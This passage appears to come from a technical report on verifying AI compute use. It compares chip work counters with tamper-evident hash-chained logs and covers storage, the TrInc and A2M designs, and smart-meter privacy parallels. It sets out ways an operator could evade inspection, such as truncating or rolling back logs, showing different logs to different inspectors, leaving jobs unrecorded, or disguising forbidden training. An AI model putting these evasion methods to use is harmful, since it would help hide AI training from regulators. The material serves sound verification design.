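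The processor must also check whether the chip did what the developer declared. If the accelerator reliably follows its instructions, reading the kernels it receives is enough. Otherwise, Petrie and Aarne suggest recomputing a random part of each result. For matrix multiplication, Alpay and Başaran (2026) used a test that needs less computation, running it on recent Nvidia GPUs in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. Suppose the chip reports that A times B equals C, where each is an n by n grid of numbers. The checker picks a random column of numbers, x, and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about n² steps, whereas repeating the multiplication takes about n³. A wrong answer passes one test at most half the time, so eight tests miss it less than 0.4% of the time. Because real chips round their results, Alpay and Başaran first measured the normal rounding error and accepted differences up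 to three times that size.

The results went into a hash-linked record with a tree for looking up individual claims, so the basic structure already works with measurements from current hardware. However, the record held only 240 benchmark observations, and ordinary software wrote it. Security tests also showed that a result that was wrong by half could pass the check if the chip's owner knew x in advance. Deriving x from the reported answer fixed this, because the owner then had to commit to an answer before learning x.

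### Storage per chip per year

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might process ten kernels a second and that a kilobyte is enough to describe each one. At that rate, the log would grow by 10 kilobytes a second, or about 315 gigabytes a year. At the example site's average speed, each entry would cover 40 trillion operations, so even a log this detailed can be much smaller than the data the chip handles.

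Real training runs launch kernels much more often. Zhou and colleagues report 10,000 to 100,000 kernel events per GPU per minute, or roughly 170 to 1,700 a second, but their entries are much shorter, at about 60 bytes each. Their 10,000-GPU cluster produces 6 to 60 gigabytes of raw records a minute, or 315 gigabytes to 3.2 terabytes per chip per year. Petrie and Aarne's total is therefore at the bottom of the observed range, even though they expected far fewer and far longer entries. If every kernel event at Tencent's rate took up a kilobyte, the log would grow by 5 to 53 terabytes per chip per year.

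Engineers can keep a more detailed record by logging every function and sampling the hardware 10,000 times a second. *EROICA* (2025), which describes another system for diagnosing slow training, puts the resulting data at 100 megabytes a second for each GPU.

The table compares these designs, assuming each chip runs all year and the operator deletes nothing. Tree hashes would add at most 64 bytes per entry. The counter rows include the 124-byte signed readings that an inspector might keep.

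| Record | Per chip per year | 10,000 chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Work counter, no readings kept | 12 bytes in total | 120 KB in total |
| Work counter, monthly readings | 1.5 KB | 15 MB |
| Work counter, daily readings | 45 KB | 450 MB |
| One 32-byte snapshot hash every ten days | 1.2 KB | 12 MB |
| One 128-byte entry a minute | 67 MB | 670 GB |
| Ten 1 KB entries a second (Petrie and Aarne) | 315 GB | 3.2 PB |
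| Every kernel, short entries (Zhou and colleagues) | 315 GB to 3.2 TB | 3.2 to 32 PB |
| Every function and hardware sample (*EROICA*) | 3.2 PB | 32,000 PB |

A log of snapshot hashes is smaller than a set of monthly counter readings, because each reading includes a signature and a hash entry doesn't. The most detailed log takes nearly three trillion times as much storage as the log of hashes. All but the first three rows of the table are event logs, and their sizes vary so much that calling logs large or small in general is not very informative.

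The snapshot row doesn't include the storage needed for the snapshots themselves. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so saving all of it every ten days would take 2.9 terabytes a year, about as much as the busiest kernel log. Shavit would save only the part that holds model weights, and the operator could delete a snapshot once inspectors no longer had a right to ask for it. Even so, the snapshot log may be among those that need the most storage, although its entries take up the fewest bytes.

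Petrie and Aarne worry about size because each chip needs the history of all the others to work out what went into its data. Each chip produces only 10 kilobytes a second, but if 100,000 chips contribute to one model and each device keeps the whole compute graph, every device receives a gigabyte a second. With a million chips, it receives 10 gigabytes a second, which is faster than solid-state drives can write. Petrie and Aarne suggest dividing the analysis among the devices, or keeping summaries where the rule allows it. To count FLOP, for example, each device could keep a 16-byte ID and a 12-byte total for every other chip, which comes to about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

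### What the chip has to protect

The chip must protect only the head (32 bytes) and a sequence number (8 bytes), however long the log on the operator's disks grows. That is 28 bytes more than a work counter, which hardly matters on a modern chip. If the log is stored as a tree, the chip also needs the hashes of the completed branches to add new entries. At one entry a minute for ten years, that is at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. A log of snapshot hashes is so small that the chip could keep all of it in protected memory, as Shavit suggests, or sign each hash and send it to a server that the inspector trusts.

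Keeping the saved head up to date is harder than finding room to store it. A work counter can be saved hourly because a safety margin covers the work done between saves, but a margin can't be added to a hash. If the power fails and the chip goes back to an hour-old head, the last hour's entries have no protection.

The chip could save the head after every entry if entries were infrequent. One entry a minute means 525,600 writes a year. At that rate, the protected flash storage in the earlier comparison, which allows 4.3 billion writes, would last thousands of years, but a TPM counter would wear out in seven months to three years. At ten entries a second, the flash would last only about 14 years. At Tencent's rates, the flash would be too slow, since each write takes about 20 milliseconds and the chip may launch more than 30 kernels in that time. A backup capacitor, which O'Gara and colleagues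 suggest for the counter, would avoid most of these writes.

Another solution is to group entries into blocks and save each block together, so that a power cut puts only the latest block at risk. Shepherd and colleagues did this on a small ARM development board, with a logger that ran inside a trusted execution environment. Each entry took five times as much storage as an unprotected one, but the logger handled 430 to 625 entries a second. That is enough for Petrie and Aarne's ten a second and for the lower end of Tencent's range. A faster processor, or one hash for each batch of kernels, could handle the higher rates.

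### Whether logs cost too much

Logging could be expensive in three ways, by slowing the chip, filling disks or producing more than anyone can read.

Slowing the chip would be the most serious drawback for operators, because computing time is so valuable. General-purpose debugging tools slow it badly. When Zhou and colleagues left PyTorch's standard profiler running throughout training, each step took 20% to 44% longer and the program eventually ran out of memory. Their own system added less than 2%. *Flare* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded only the most important operations, mainly matrix multiplication and communication, and added an average of 0.43% on 1,024 GPUs at Ant Group. In *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026), recording times and message details on 8 to 64 GPUs added less than 4%, but copying the data inside the messages added more. *CCL-Bench 1.0* reports only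 0.22%, but from six training steps on two GPUs, and results varied by more than that between steps.

These tools run on machines the operator controls, so the measurements include the overhead of collecting the information but not of protecting it. Hashing is unlikely to add much overhead. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a system for ordinary servers that protects records inside the operating system, and finds it practical even under heavy load. Nobody has measured the overhead of a protected logger built into an AI chip.

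At assumed round prices of $100 per terabyte of disk space and $25,000 per accelerator, storing a year of one entry a minute costs less than a cent per chip. Petrie and Aarne's log costs about $32, or 0.13% of the price of the chip, and the busiest kernel log costs about $315, or 1.3%. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases and 5% if regulation required it, so all three logs are plausible for an operator to keep for a year. The most detailed record would cost $315,000, more than twelve times as much as the chip.

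Operators can also choose what to record. Cui and colleagues found that PyTorch's profiler wrote 5.5 gigabytes for each training step on 512 GPUs, or 451 megabytes after compression. Their selective system wrote 1.5 megabytes of logs per GPU in a real training run on 1,536 GPUs. An inspector would need to be more careful about leaving things out, because an operator who knows which operations go unrecorded could hide work in them.

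The main burden of a detailed log is the time people need to read it. If the example site runs 200 jobs a day and an inspector spends five minutes on each, a year of job entries takes about 6,100 hours to read, or three or four people working full time. With one entry per chip per minute, the site produces 5.3 billion entries a year. Someone reading one entry per second for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would read 6.3 million, so reading them all would take about 830 people. If each chip logged ten entries per second, it would take about half a million people.

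The example site would produce 100 megabytes of log data a second under Petrie and Aarne's estimate, and a single processor core can hash that as it arrives. But recomputing the hashes shows only that the entries haven't changed. Baker and colleagues list three ways to judge whether the entries describe permitted work. Fixed software tests are predictable, but their designers must anticipate every kind of workload, though strict rules about the format of declarations would help. Human auditors can follow up anything odd, but there are few of them. AI auditors could combine the speed of software with some of the flexibility of human auditors, though Baker and colleagues, writing in 2025, were unsure when they would be reliable enough. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a language model on the monitored hardware, or on a secure machine beside it, to review kernel logs.

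Sampling reduces the work much more. If 1% of the entries are false and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With a tree, those 300 entries and their proofs take up about 230 kilobytes for a year of one-a-minute entries and less than 600 kilobytes for Petrie and Aarne's 315-gigabyte log, so a much larger log gives the inspector little more data to handle. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single false entry among millions. The inspector also needs a way to check each sampled entry against evidence outside the log, such as repeating the computation.

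Tencent's engineers face a similar reading problem and solve it with summaries. Training repeats the same kernels thousands of times, and chips with the same role should take about the same time to run them. For each kind of kernel, the software groups similar running times and keeps only the number of runs, the median time and the time that 99% of runs stay under. This reduces 10 megabytes per GPU per training step to 2.7 kilobytes. The software then compares the chips, and engineers open the full record only for the few that look unusual.

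An inspector could use the same method to find chips whose work doesn't match the declared job. However, Zhou and colleagues designed it to find faults, not deliberate concealment, and an operator who knew the method could try to make forbidden work produce ordinary running times. The summaries would also have to come from protected hardware, or the inspector would have to recompute a random selection of them from the full records before the operator deleted those records.

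## Detecting deleted, withheld and missing records

The operator stores the log's entries and passes the inspector's requests to the chips, so some of what the chips recorded may never reach the inspector. The cause could be a failed disk or a deliberate deletion. Whether the inspector notices depends on which records are missing and whether the chip has kept anything to compare the remaining records with.

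### Ways a record can fall short

The three-entry log worked out earlier had entries of 520, 208 and 312, with hashes of 5281, 9121 and 1489. The middle entry was a training job. If the operator deletes it and leaves the rest of the file alone, the inspector will recalculate the last hash from the two remaining entries, get 1649 instead of 1489, and know that something is wrong.

But anyone can compute the hash function, so the operator could also change 1489 to 1649 in the file, and the file would then be consistent. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Someone who controls both the log and the software that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point onwards. A chain therefore protects its entries only if a later hash is stored where the operator can't change it, for example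 in the chip's protected memory or the inspector's own files.

Truncation, the removal of the newest entries, is easier still. If the operator deletes only the third entry, the file contains 520 and 208 with the hash 9121, just as it did before the third job. *BioFirewall* notes that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks like a complete but shorter one. The remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. A signed head from the chip supplies both. If it gives three entries and the hash 1489, a two-entry file is incomplete.

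Cryptographers have also tried to prevent truncation without special hardware. According to Shepherd and colleagues, Ma and colleagues merged the signatures on all the entries into one, so that an intruder couldn't cut off the end of the log and leave a valid signature. Hartung later found attacks that recovered the secret key from two versions of this scheme and from a successor. Even an unbroken scheme would not stop an operator who had saved last week's log and its merged signature from presenting them as current.

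If the operator discards the whole log, a bare chain (a file of entries and hashes, with no signed head) offers no evidence of the deletion. The operator could start a new chain from the public starting value, and it would pass every check. With a signed head, the inspector would at least know how many entries had existed.

If the operator can roll back the chip itself by restoring an older copy of its saved state, the chip will sign an old total or an old head together with the inspector's new nonce. The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the total or head may still be out of date. Suppose a chip at the example site starts the month at 5.20×10^21 FLOP, and on day 20 the operator restores the state from day 10. The reading at the end of the month is 5.89×10^21 instead of 6.24×10^21, so a third of the month's work is missing from the total. The inspector can't detect this by comparing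 the reading with the previous one, because the total has still gone up. Preventing rollback requires memory that the operator can't restore to an earlier state.

A counter in such memory can protect other data from rollback, but an attacker can still restore any state saved under the current counter value without causing a mismatch. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on how replicated servers recover from crashes, calls this gap a rollback window. A chip that saved its log's head every minute but advanced its protected counter every hour would have an hour-long window.

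An operator might also show different records to different inspectors, which computer scientists call equivocation. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a file server with two customers. The first customer makes a change, and the server leaves it out of the history it sends to the second, who then adds another change. Each customer's history is internally consistent, so neither will discover the discrepancy unless they compare histories. An AI company could likewise keep one log for a national regulator and another for a treaty body. If the chip is meant to sign only one hash for each entry number, two signed heads that give different hashes for entry 900 prove a violation or a fault.

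That check fails if the two inspectors read two separate logs, each properly signed. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, address this problem in a system that logs every piece of user data an AI service sends out. They give each log its own permanent key pair, and the AI service reports which log it writes to, so users can confirm that they are reading the same log. An inspector could use each chip's certified identity in the same way.

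| What happened | Work counter | Bare hash chain | Check that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry removed from the middle | Total unaffected | Hashes don't match, unless the operator recalculated them | Head signed by the chip |
| Truncation | Total unaffected | Nothing looks wrong | New signed head with the number of entries |
| Whole log discarded | Total unaffected | No log, or a new one that looks valid | New signed head; copies outside the site |
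| Rollback of the chip | Total too low, but perhaps still above the last reading | Valid but shorter log | Memory the operator can't restore |
| Two versions for two inspectors | One total at any moment | Two valid logs | Inspectors compare signed heads from the same chip |
| Reading withheld | Next reading includes the work | Entries can still arrive later, if the operator keeps them | Deadlines for readings |
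| Work never recorded | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence from outside the record |

### Lost readings and lost entries

The counter's resistance to deletion depends on three premises:

1. All new work raises W.
2. Nothing lowers W.
3. The inspector has genuine readings from the start and end of the period.

If all three hold, losing a reading between two others hides the timing of the work but not the total. With one weekly reading missing, a chip that was idle for one week and ran at full speed the next would look the same as one that ran at half speed for both. That could matter if the inspector was looking for a short, intense training run.

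A log's head depends on everything before it, but it can't be used to recover lost entries. A later hash can show that an early entry is missing, but if the last entry disappears, the file contains no later hash to show the loss.

Keeping the log's head on the chip removes much of the counter's advantage in detection, because 40 bytes of protected memory for the head and the number of entries let the inspector detect any deletion from the log. The counter is still better at preserving evidence. If an operator wipes every disk at the site, the counter still gives the month's total, while the protected memory gives only the number of lost entries. An operator hiding a forbidden training run might delete the log and blame a disk failure if the penalty for poor record-keeping were lower than the penalty for the run. Rules that rely on logs therefore need a serious penalty for missing entries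 or a requirement to store copies elsewhere.

If a counter's final reading is missing, no later reading can make up for it. If a chip breaks, or the operator says it did, the inspector can only assume that it ran at full speed since the previous reading. For an H100, that is up to 2.56×10^21 FLOP in a month. About 3,900 chips that failed just before a monthly reading could therefore have done 10^25 FLOP between them. With daily readings, it would take about 117,000 chips. This makes frequent readings useful, even though losing one usually does little harm.

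The chip could also enforce the deadline. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme called offline licensing, in which chips periodically send out certificates of their work and lose some of their functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time. A chip would lose these functions if its operator withheld a certificate, but also if an honest operator's connection to the inspector failed, so the deadline would have to allow for ordinary outages.

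### Weak points of the counter

An error in the earlier of two counter readings carries over into the difference between them. If an inspector copied a starting value of 5.50×10^21 from the operator's paperwork when the true value was 5.20×10^21, the month's 1.04×10^21 FLOP would look like 0.74×10^21. The inspector can avoid this by taking a signed reading when the chip arrives, or by having the manufacturer certify that the counter left the factory at zero. Logs also need a trustworthy starting point, since a log that begins on the day of the first inspection contains nothing about the months before.

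A single reset erases a counter's entire total, whereas an operator who deletes 1% of a log's entries leaves the other 99%. Suppose one signed reading is 6.24×10^21 FLOP and the next is 0.40×10^21. The inspector can tell that the counter was reset and that the chip has done 0.40×10^21 FLOP since then, but not how much it did between the first reading and the reset. The inspector still knows the total up to the first reading, because the signed copy is on file.

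When a record doesn't match the chip, the mismatch alone isn't enough to identify the cause. *Chimera* notes that a restarted server whose saved state doesn't match its counter can't distinguish an ordinary crash from a deliberate rollback. *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) takes a cautious approach, in which the trusted part of the machine stops working after any unscheduled restart and starts again only when enough other machines supply matching signed statements of its last counter value. This suits servers that can cover for one another, but an AI chip would have to stay off after every power cut until an inspector cleared it, which would be expensive for an honest operator.

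A gap between the total and the declared work can also have an innocent explanation. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, recalculating intermediate results raises the total from the declared 10^25 FLOP to 1.5×10^25. A second training run could also account for the extra 0.5×10^25 FLOP, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### TrInc and the attested log

Researchers studied the relationship between counters and logs in detail before anyone proposed either for AI chips. In 2007, Chun and colleagues proposed attested append-only memory (A2M), a trusted module containing a log. Programs could add entries but not change old ones, and the module signed statements about the log's contents. Levin and colleagues worried that designers of distributed systems would hesitate to rely on a module with so much storage and complexity. They proposed a smaller device, TrInc (short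 for "trusted incrementer"), and showed that a counter and a key could do the same job.

A TrInc device has an identity, I, and one or more counters. Each counter has its own identity, i, and a current value, c. The central operation is Attest(i, c′, h), where c′ is the new value the owner wants and h is the hash of a message. The device first checks that counter i exists and that c′ is not lower than c. It then signs a statement containing

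(I, i, c, c′, h),

saves a copy in a short queue, sets the counter to c′ and returns the statement.

Each number can be used only once because the signed statement includes both the old and the new value of the counter. Suppose the counter is at 46 and the owner records a training job as entry 47. The signed statement runs from 46 to 47. If the owner later tries to pass off a different job as entry 47, the device can produce only a statement that runs from 47 to 47, because the counter has already reached 47. Anyone who receives that statement can see that it doesn't record a new entry. The owner can skip numbers, but a jump from 47 to 55 appears in the statement, and nobody can fill in the skipped numbers later.

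Statements that leave the counter unchanged serve as status checks. The inspector sends a nonce, and the owner calls Attest with c′ equal to c and the nonce in place of the message hash. The result proves that the counter had reached at least that value after the inspector sent the nonce. If the value is 900, the inspector knows to ask for every entry up to 900.

Levin and colleagues list four ways in which an owner could still obtain contradictory statements: the counter goes down, someone breaks the cryptography, two counters have the same identity, or two devices have the same identity. The device keeps counter identities unique by numbering each new counter with another counter that never goes down. An owner can delete a counter and create a replacement starting at zero, but the replacement has a new identity. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) shows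 why unique identities aren't enough unless recipients know which counter to expect. Two counters on one device can each assign the number 47 to a different message, so an owner could show each recipient a different message with the same number.

The device keeps a queue of recent statements, perhaps ten, so the owner can still collect them after a power failure. Without the queue, if the power went off after the counter advanced but before the owner had saved the statement, entry 47 would be missing and an honest owner would look dishonest. When the device restarts, it deletes any statement in the queue that is ahead of the counter. Otherwise, an owner who cut the power at the right moment could get two statements for one number.

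Levin and colleagues then used two such counters to build an append-only log whose entries sit in ordinary, untrusted storage. The high counter, H, gives the number of the newest entry, and the low counter, L, gives the oldest one the owner still has to keep. The log works as follows:

- To add an entry, the owner calls Attest to raise H by one and bind the new number to the entry's hash, then saves the entry and the statement on disk.
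- To look up an entry between L and H, the owner sends the inspector the entry and its statement from the disk, without using the device.
- If the inspector asks for an entry below L, the owner returns a signed statement of L, with the nonce, to show that the log no longer includes it. If the entry is above H, a signed statement of H shows that it doesn't exist yet.
- To show where the log ends, the owner sends the newest entry with a signed statement of H that includes the inspector's nonce.
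- To delete old entries, the owner removes them from the disk and raises L.

If the lowest entry number still kept (L) is 1 and the highest issued (H) is 900, an owner who secretly deletes entry 500 can't produce the entry, a statement that it has been dropped from the log, or a statement that it doesn't exist yet. Removing entries from the end of the log is also detectable, because the signed value of H is then higher than the number of the last entry on the disk. Planned deletion is still possible and leaves a signed trace. For AI chips, this scheme would suit a rule that let operators discard entries after a year, provided that the inspector had to approve each increase in L.

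Levin and colleagues tested both designs on a smartcard. Adding an entry took 188 milliseconds with TrInc and 552 with A2M. Looking up an existing entry took about 0.01 milliseconds with TrInc, because it only read the computer's memory, and 304 with A2M. Deletion was the only operation that was slower with TrInc, at 188 milliseconds against 29. At about five entries a second, the smartcard could keep up with one entry a minute, but not with Petrie and Aarne's ten kernels a second. Newer hardware is far faster. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) puts counters and keys in a network card that signs messages as they pass through, and builds a version of A2M on it with the log in untrusted memory. The approach had a third to a fifth of the delay of software running in trusted execution environments.

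The counter's location matters as much as its speed. Chun and colleagues considered five places for a trusted log, including a separate virtual machine and the software that manages virtual machines. They concluded that only dedicated hardware and a service that someone else runs are safe against a dishonest owner.

### The minimum amount of trusted memory

A counter uses close to the least memory that can prevent a device from signing contradictory statements. Levin and colleagues prove this by counting the states a device can be in. Suppose an owner needs n signed statements and the device has fewer than log₂(n) bits of memory. A device with b bits has 2^b possible states, so this one has fewer than n and must be in the same state before two of the n requests. At the later request, its memory contains no record of the earlier one, so the owner can obtain a statement that contradicts the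 one already signed.

With two bits, for example, a device can count from 0 to 3 before it has to return to 0, so it is in the same state at the fifth request as at the first. It could refuse the fifth request, but that would stop an honest owner from working.

In practice the minimum is small. A chip that wrote one entry a minute for ten years would need 23 bits, and one that recorded 100,000 kernels a minute for ten years would need 39. TrInc's statements also make a protected hash unnecessary, since each entry has its own signed number. But the device has to sign every entry, while a chain needs only one signature, for its head.

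The argument covers only the memory a device needs to keep its reports consistent with one another. To restore deleted entries, a device would also need enough space to store them.

### How a correct count can hide an item

Levin and colleagues also tried TrInc on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people download a file in pieces and trade the pieces with each other. A participant can gain by hiding pieces. If two neighbours both want pieces p and q, and the participant admits to having only p, both download p. They then have nothing new to trade and have to come back to the participant for q.

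Having everyone sign the number of pieces they have, along with a list of them, doesn't stop someone from hiding a piece. Suppose Mallory receives piece a from Alice and signs the statement "one piece: a". Mallory then receives b from Bob and c from Charlie, and sends both of them the signed statement "two pieces: b and c". The count has gone from one to two, as it should, and Alice, Bob and Charlie each see the piece they sent. Mallory has three pieces but has reported only two, without giving two statements for the same number.

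The solution is for each statement to name the most recently received piece. Bob expects a statement that names b as the latest piece, and Charlie expects one that names c. These must be separate statements with separate numbers, so Mallory's counter must reach three. In a test with 23 downloaders, the one that hid pieces took 27% longer than the others did on average, because its neighbours would not send it more pieces until it reported the ones it had.

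The same mistake is possible in an event log for AI chips. If the operator's software decides when one job ends and the next begins, it could run three jobs and ask the chip to sign entries for two. The entry numbers would have no gaps, and the chain would be valid. To detect the omission, someone would need evidence of the third job from outside the log, such as from the customer who ordered it or another chip that exchanged data with this one, and would then have to look for its entry. A hardware work counter would still include the third job in its total, because it advances with every operation whether or not anyone reports the job.

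### Whether logs are more powerful than counters

Levin and colleagues built a trusted log from counters, so a log can't prevent any contradiction that counters can't. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) divides trusted hardware into two classes and places both trusted counters and trusted logs in the weaker one. The stronger class consists of shared memory with access rules, such as a register that one participant can write to and everyone can read.

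Shared registers prevent equivocation, as do counters and logs, but they differ when messages are late. With shared registers, each participant writes a message and then reads everyone else's, so of any two honest participants, at least the one that writes second sees the other's message. With counters and logs, a valid message can be delayed in the network, and a participant can't wait for it forever because the sender may have failed. Ben-David and Nayak proved that this makes counters and logs strictly weaker than shared registers, except in some small cases where at most one participant can be faulty.

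Neither a counter nor a log can force an operator to deliver anything to inspectors. To detect operators who show different logs to different inspectors, every inspector can post each signed head on a public register before reading what the others have posted. At least one of any two inspectors with conflicting heads will then see the conflict. *BioFirewall* recommends a similar measure, having a second party keep a permanent public list of heads.

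Bessani and colleagues distinguish between detecting contradictions and preventing them. To detect them, recipients need an unbroken series of numbered statements. If a machine has signed conflicting statements as numbers 47 and 55 and withholds number 55, recipients stop at 54 and accept nothing further. To prevent contradictions, the trusted hardware gives each statement a label that everyone can work out in advance, and never signs two statements with the same label. Recipients can then check one statement without seeing the others. An AI chip could label an entry "chip 512, operating hour 700", and two inspectors who asked for that entry would have to receive the same one. This makes the trusted hardware somewhat more complex, because it has to apply the labelling rule itself.

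These results concern consistency. A counter that matches a log on consistency still doesn't contain the log's information. TrInc's counter numbers the entries, but the descriptions of the work remain on the operator's disks.

### Unregistered chips and unmeasured work

A record can only cover chips that the inspector knows about. Suppose the operator of the example site has another 1,000 chips in an undeclared building. At the same average speed, they would do 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days, and the 10,000 registered chips could have accurate counters and complete logs the whole time.

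Proposals for compute accounting therefore begin with the number of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that each certificate of work could state how much computation it represents. If the inspector already knows the total from another source, such as chip counts and running hours, the operator can account for all of it only by handing over every certificate. Under a similar condition in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer who wants to prove that it hasn't trained a model above some threshold must declare workloads that add up to the full capacity of its data centres. In both cases, someone has to establish the total independently, for example through chip sales records or physical inspections.

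Work on a registered chip can also go unmeasured. A meter might not count some types of operation, or a fault might stop it while the chip keeps running. The counter's total is then too low, even though its signature is valid. Logs have the same weakness wherever events pass through software the operator controls. Shepherd and colleagues don't try to protect entries that a device creates after an attacker has taken over its operating system, because the attacker can alter messages before they reach the protected logger.

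One way to reduce the risk of missing records is to require a log entry before work can proceed. In Shiina and colleagues' system, data can't leave the protected area until the log has confirmed an entry for it. When they deliberately made the log fail, the data stayed inside. They also compared the log with an independent record of what the outside services had received, and all 13,402 requests matched an entry. A chip could similarly hold back each kernel until its logger had accepted an entry, though the logger would have to be very fast to handle thousands of kernels a minute. Inspectors would still need a measurement from outside the chip, such as its power use or network traffic, to test whether any work was bypassing the logger.

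## What each record reveals to inspectors

Records that help inspectors detect cheating can also reveal an honest company's secrets, both through what they state and through what an inspector can infer from them. At the example site, the operator declares that serving users took 8.3×10^24 FLOP in the month. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a rival who saw that figure and knew that the model had 100 billion parameters could estimate that the site had processed about 40 trillion tokens. The rival could then multiply by the advertised price per token to get a rough estimate of revenue, even though the counters don't record users or prices.

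### The privacy of a single total

A work counter seems to protect secrets well because it holds only one number, inspectors rarely read it, and it doesn't record what the work was for. The digital-rights group EFF similarly points out that a single monthly reading from an old household electricity meter doesn't show how the home uses energy over the course of a day. If a chip's counter rises by 1.04×10^21 FLOP in a month, an inspector can work out that the chip averaged about 40% of its peak speed, but countless different schedules would give the same total.

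At a site with 10,000 chips, the inspector gets 10,000 counter readings. Suppose 2,000 of the chips spent the whole month on training jobs that kept them in step with one another. Their totals would be almost identical, while the totals of the chips serving users would vary with demand. An inspector could probably identify and count the training chips by sorting the readings by size. A single total for the whole site would hide this, but the inspector would need a way to confirm that the operator had added up the readings correctly.

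Adding detail to a counter makes it more useful to inspectors but also discloses more about the developer's work. Separate totals for each number format would make the count easier to compare with a legal threshold, but they would also show whether a developer had switched its training to 8-bit numbers, which competitors might want to know. A second total for memory traffic would help an inspector distinguish training from serving, but it would also help a spy who obtained the record do so.

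Inspectors can often recognise an activity from its pattern over time, even without labels, so leaving labels out offers less protection than it seems to. The more often inspectors read the counter, the more of the pattern they see.

### How often inspectors read the counter

Over 30 days, an inspector gets one difference in each chip's total from monthly readings, 720 from hourly readings, and about 2.6 million from readings every second. These differences, plotted in order, form a usage curve. The right-hand column of the table gives judgements about what such a curve could show at the example site.

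| Time between readings | Differences per chip in 30 days | What the pattern could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | Average speed |
| 1 day | 30 | The days on which long training runs began and ended |
| 1 hour | 720 | The daily rise and fall in users' requests; long breakdowns |
| 1 minute | 43,200 | Short experiments; pauses to save a copy of the model |
| 1 second | 2,592,000 | Individual training steps |

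Training proceeds in steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of text and then update the model's parameters. If a step takes ten seconds, hourly readings average over 360 steps and show only a steady level, but readings every second could show where each step begins and ends. Suppose 2,000 chips train together at the site's average speed. In ten seconds they do

2,000 × 4×10^14 × 10 = 8×10^18 FLOP.

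An observer who knew the model had 100 billion parameters could use the rule of thumb for training to calculate that each batch contained about 13 million tokens. Developers often keep such details secret.

If inspectors read the counter once a second, the saved readings are effectively an event log of amounts. At 124 bytes each, they would take up about 320 megabytes per chip per month, compared with 5.5 megabytes for a log with one 128-byte entry a minute. The counter's records therefore stay small and reveal little only if a rule limits how often inspectors may read it. Inspectors have good reason to want frequent readings, which limit how much work a breakdown just before a reading could hide. The operator could enforce an agreed schedule by ignoring extra requests.

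An operator could also flatten the curve by filling quiet periods with useless work. To hide the pattern completely, the operator would have to run each chip at its peak all month, for a total of 2.56×10^21 FLOP per chip, about 59% of it useless. The electricity would be expensive, and the inflated total might look like evidence of a large undeclared run.

### Lessons from household electricity meters

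Electricity companies have already made this change. The traditional household meter is a cumulative counter that someone reads once a month. A smart meter set to 15-minute intervals takes 2,880 readings a month, according to EFF.

In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter* (2010), Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues showed how much a home's power readings can reveal. They recorded the total power use of three homes every second for two months. Their software grouped similar patterns of power use without information about which appliances had caused them. They then filtered out appliances that run automatically, such as refrigerators, using periods when little else was happening. They interpreted the remaining patterns using diaries that the residents kept for at least three days.

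The researchers produced a month-long chart of when people were probably in one of the homes. In the readings from one breakfast, the software separated the stove, the coffee maker, the toaster and two computer screens, even though they overlapped. When the researchers plotted the same breakfast at 30-second intervals, the plot showed little about the separate appliances. They judged that hourly readings could show whether someone had stayed at home during sick leave, but that telling a hot breakfast from a cold one would require readings every second. The study covered only three homes, so it shows that such inferences are possible but not how often they would be right.

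In a much larger study, *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the interval. They used a year of data from 1,208 Austrian homes and trained software to guess eight facts about a household from one week of readings, at intervals from 15 minutes to seven days. They scored the guesses from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). For whether the home was large, whether it was an apartment and whether it had a heat pump, the best scores fell from about 0.65 at 15 minutes to roughly 0.36 at the longest intervals.

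Most of the information was lost between hourly and daily readings. Hourly readings were almost as revealing as 15-minute ones, and weekly readings almost as revealing as daily ones. Coarser readings obscured habits, such as using a swimming pool, more than permanent features, such as the size of the home, because a large home tends to have higher minimum consumption all year. AI chips may follow a similar pattern. Daily readings would probably hide the details of experiments but still reveal the size of a site's main training cluster and how busy it usually was.

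Removing the names from the readings may do little to hide whose they are. *Unique in the Smart Grid* (2022) found that individual households' electricity consumption records in a large real dataset were highly distinctive, so someone with other information about a household could find its record in an anonymous collection. A chip's usage curve could be just as recognisable to a cloud customer who knew when a particular job started and stopped.

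The risk extends beyond homes. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) warns that the power use of factories and data centres may reveal the state of a business to its competitors.

Courts have had to decide whether inferences of this kind count as disclosure. Residents of Naperville, Illinois, sued over the city's smart meters, which took readings every 15 minutes and which residents had to accept if they wanted electricity. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (Kanne, 2018), a federal appeals court accepted for the purposes of the appeal that the data showed when people were at home, asleep or eating. It rejected the idea that information doesn't count if someone has to infer it, and held that collecting the readings was a search under the US Constitution.

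The court still found the search reasonable, partly because the electricity company collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. Kanne warned that the answer could change if the city took readings at shorter intervals or gave the police easier access. The ruling relies on the special legal protection of the home, so AI companies can't assume that it covers data centres. But the interval between readings and who can see them also matter for a work counter. Hourly readings are less risky if a domestic auditor keeps them confidential than if a rival government has them.

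### Recognising what a chip is doing

Researchers have recently tried to recognise AI workloads from similar signals. They want to help inspectors catch hidden training, but the same methods would work for anyone trying to learn a company's plans.

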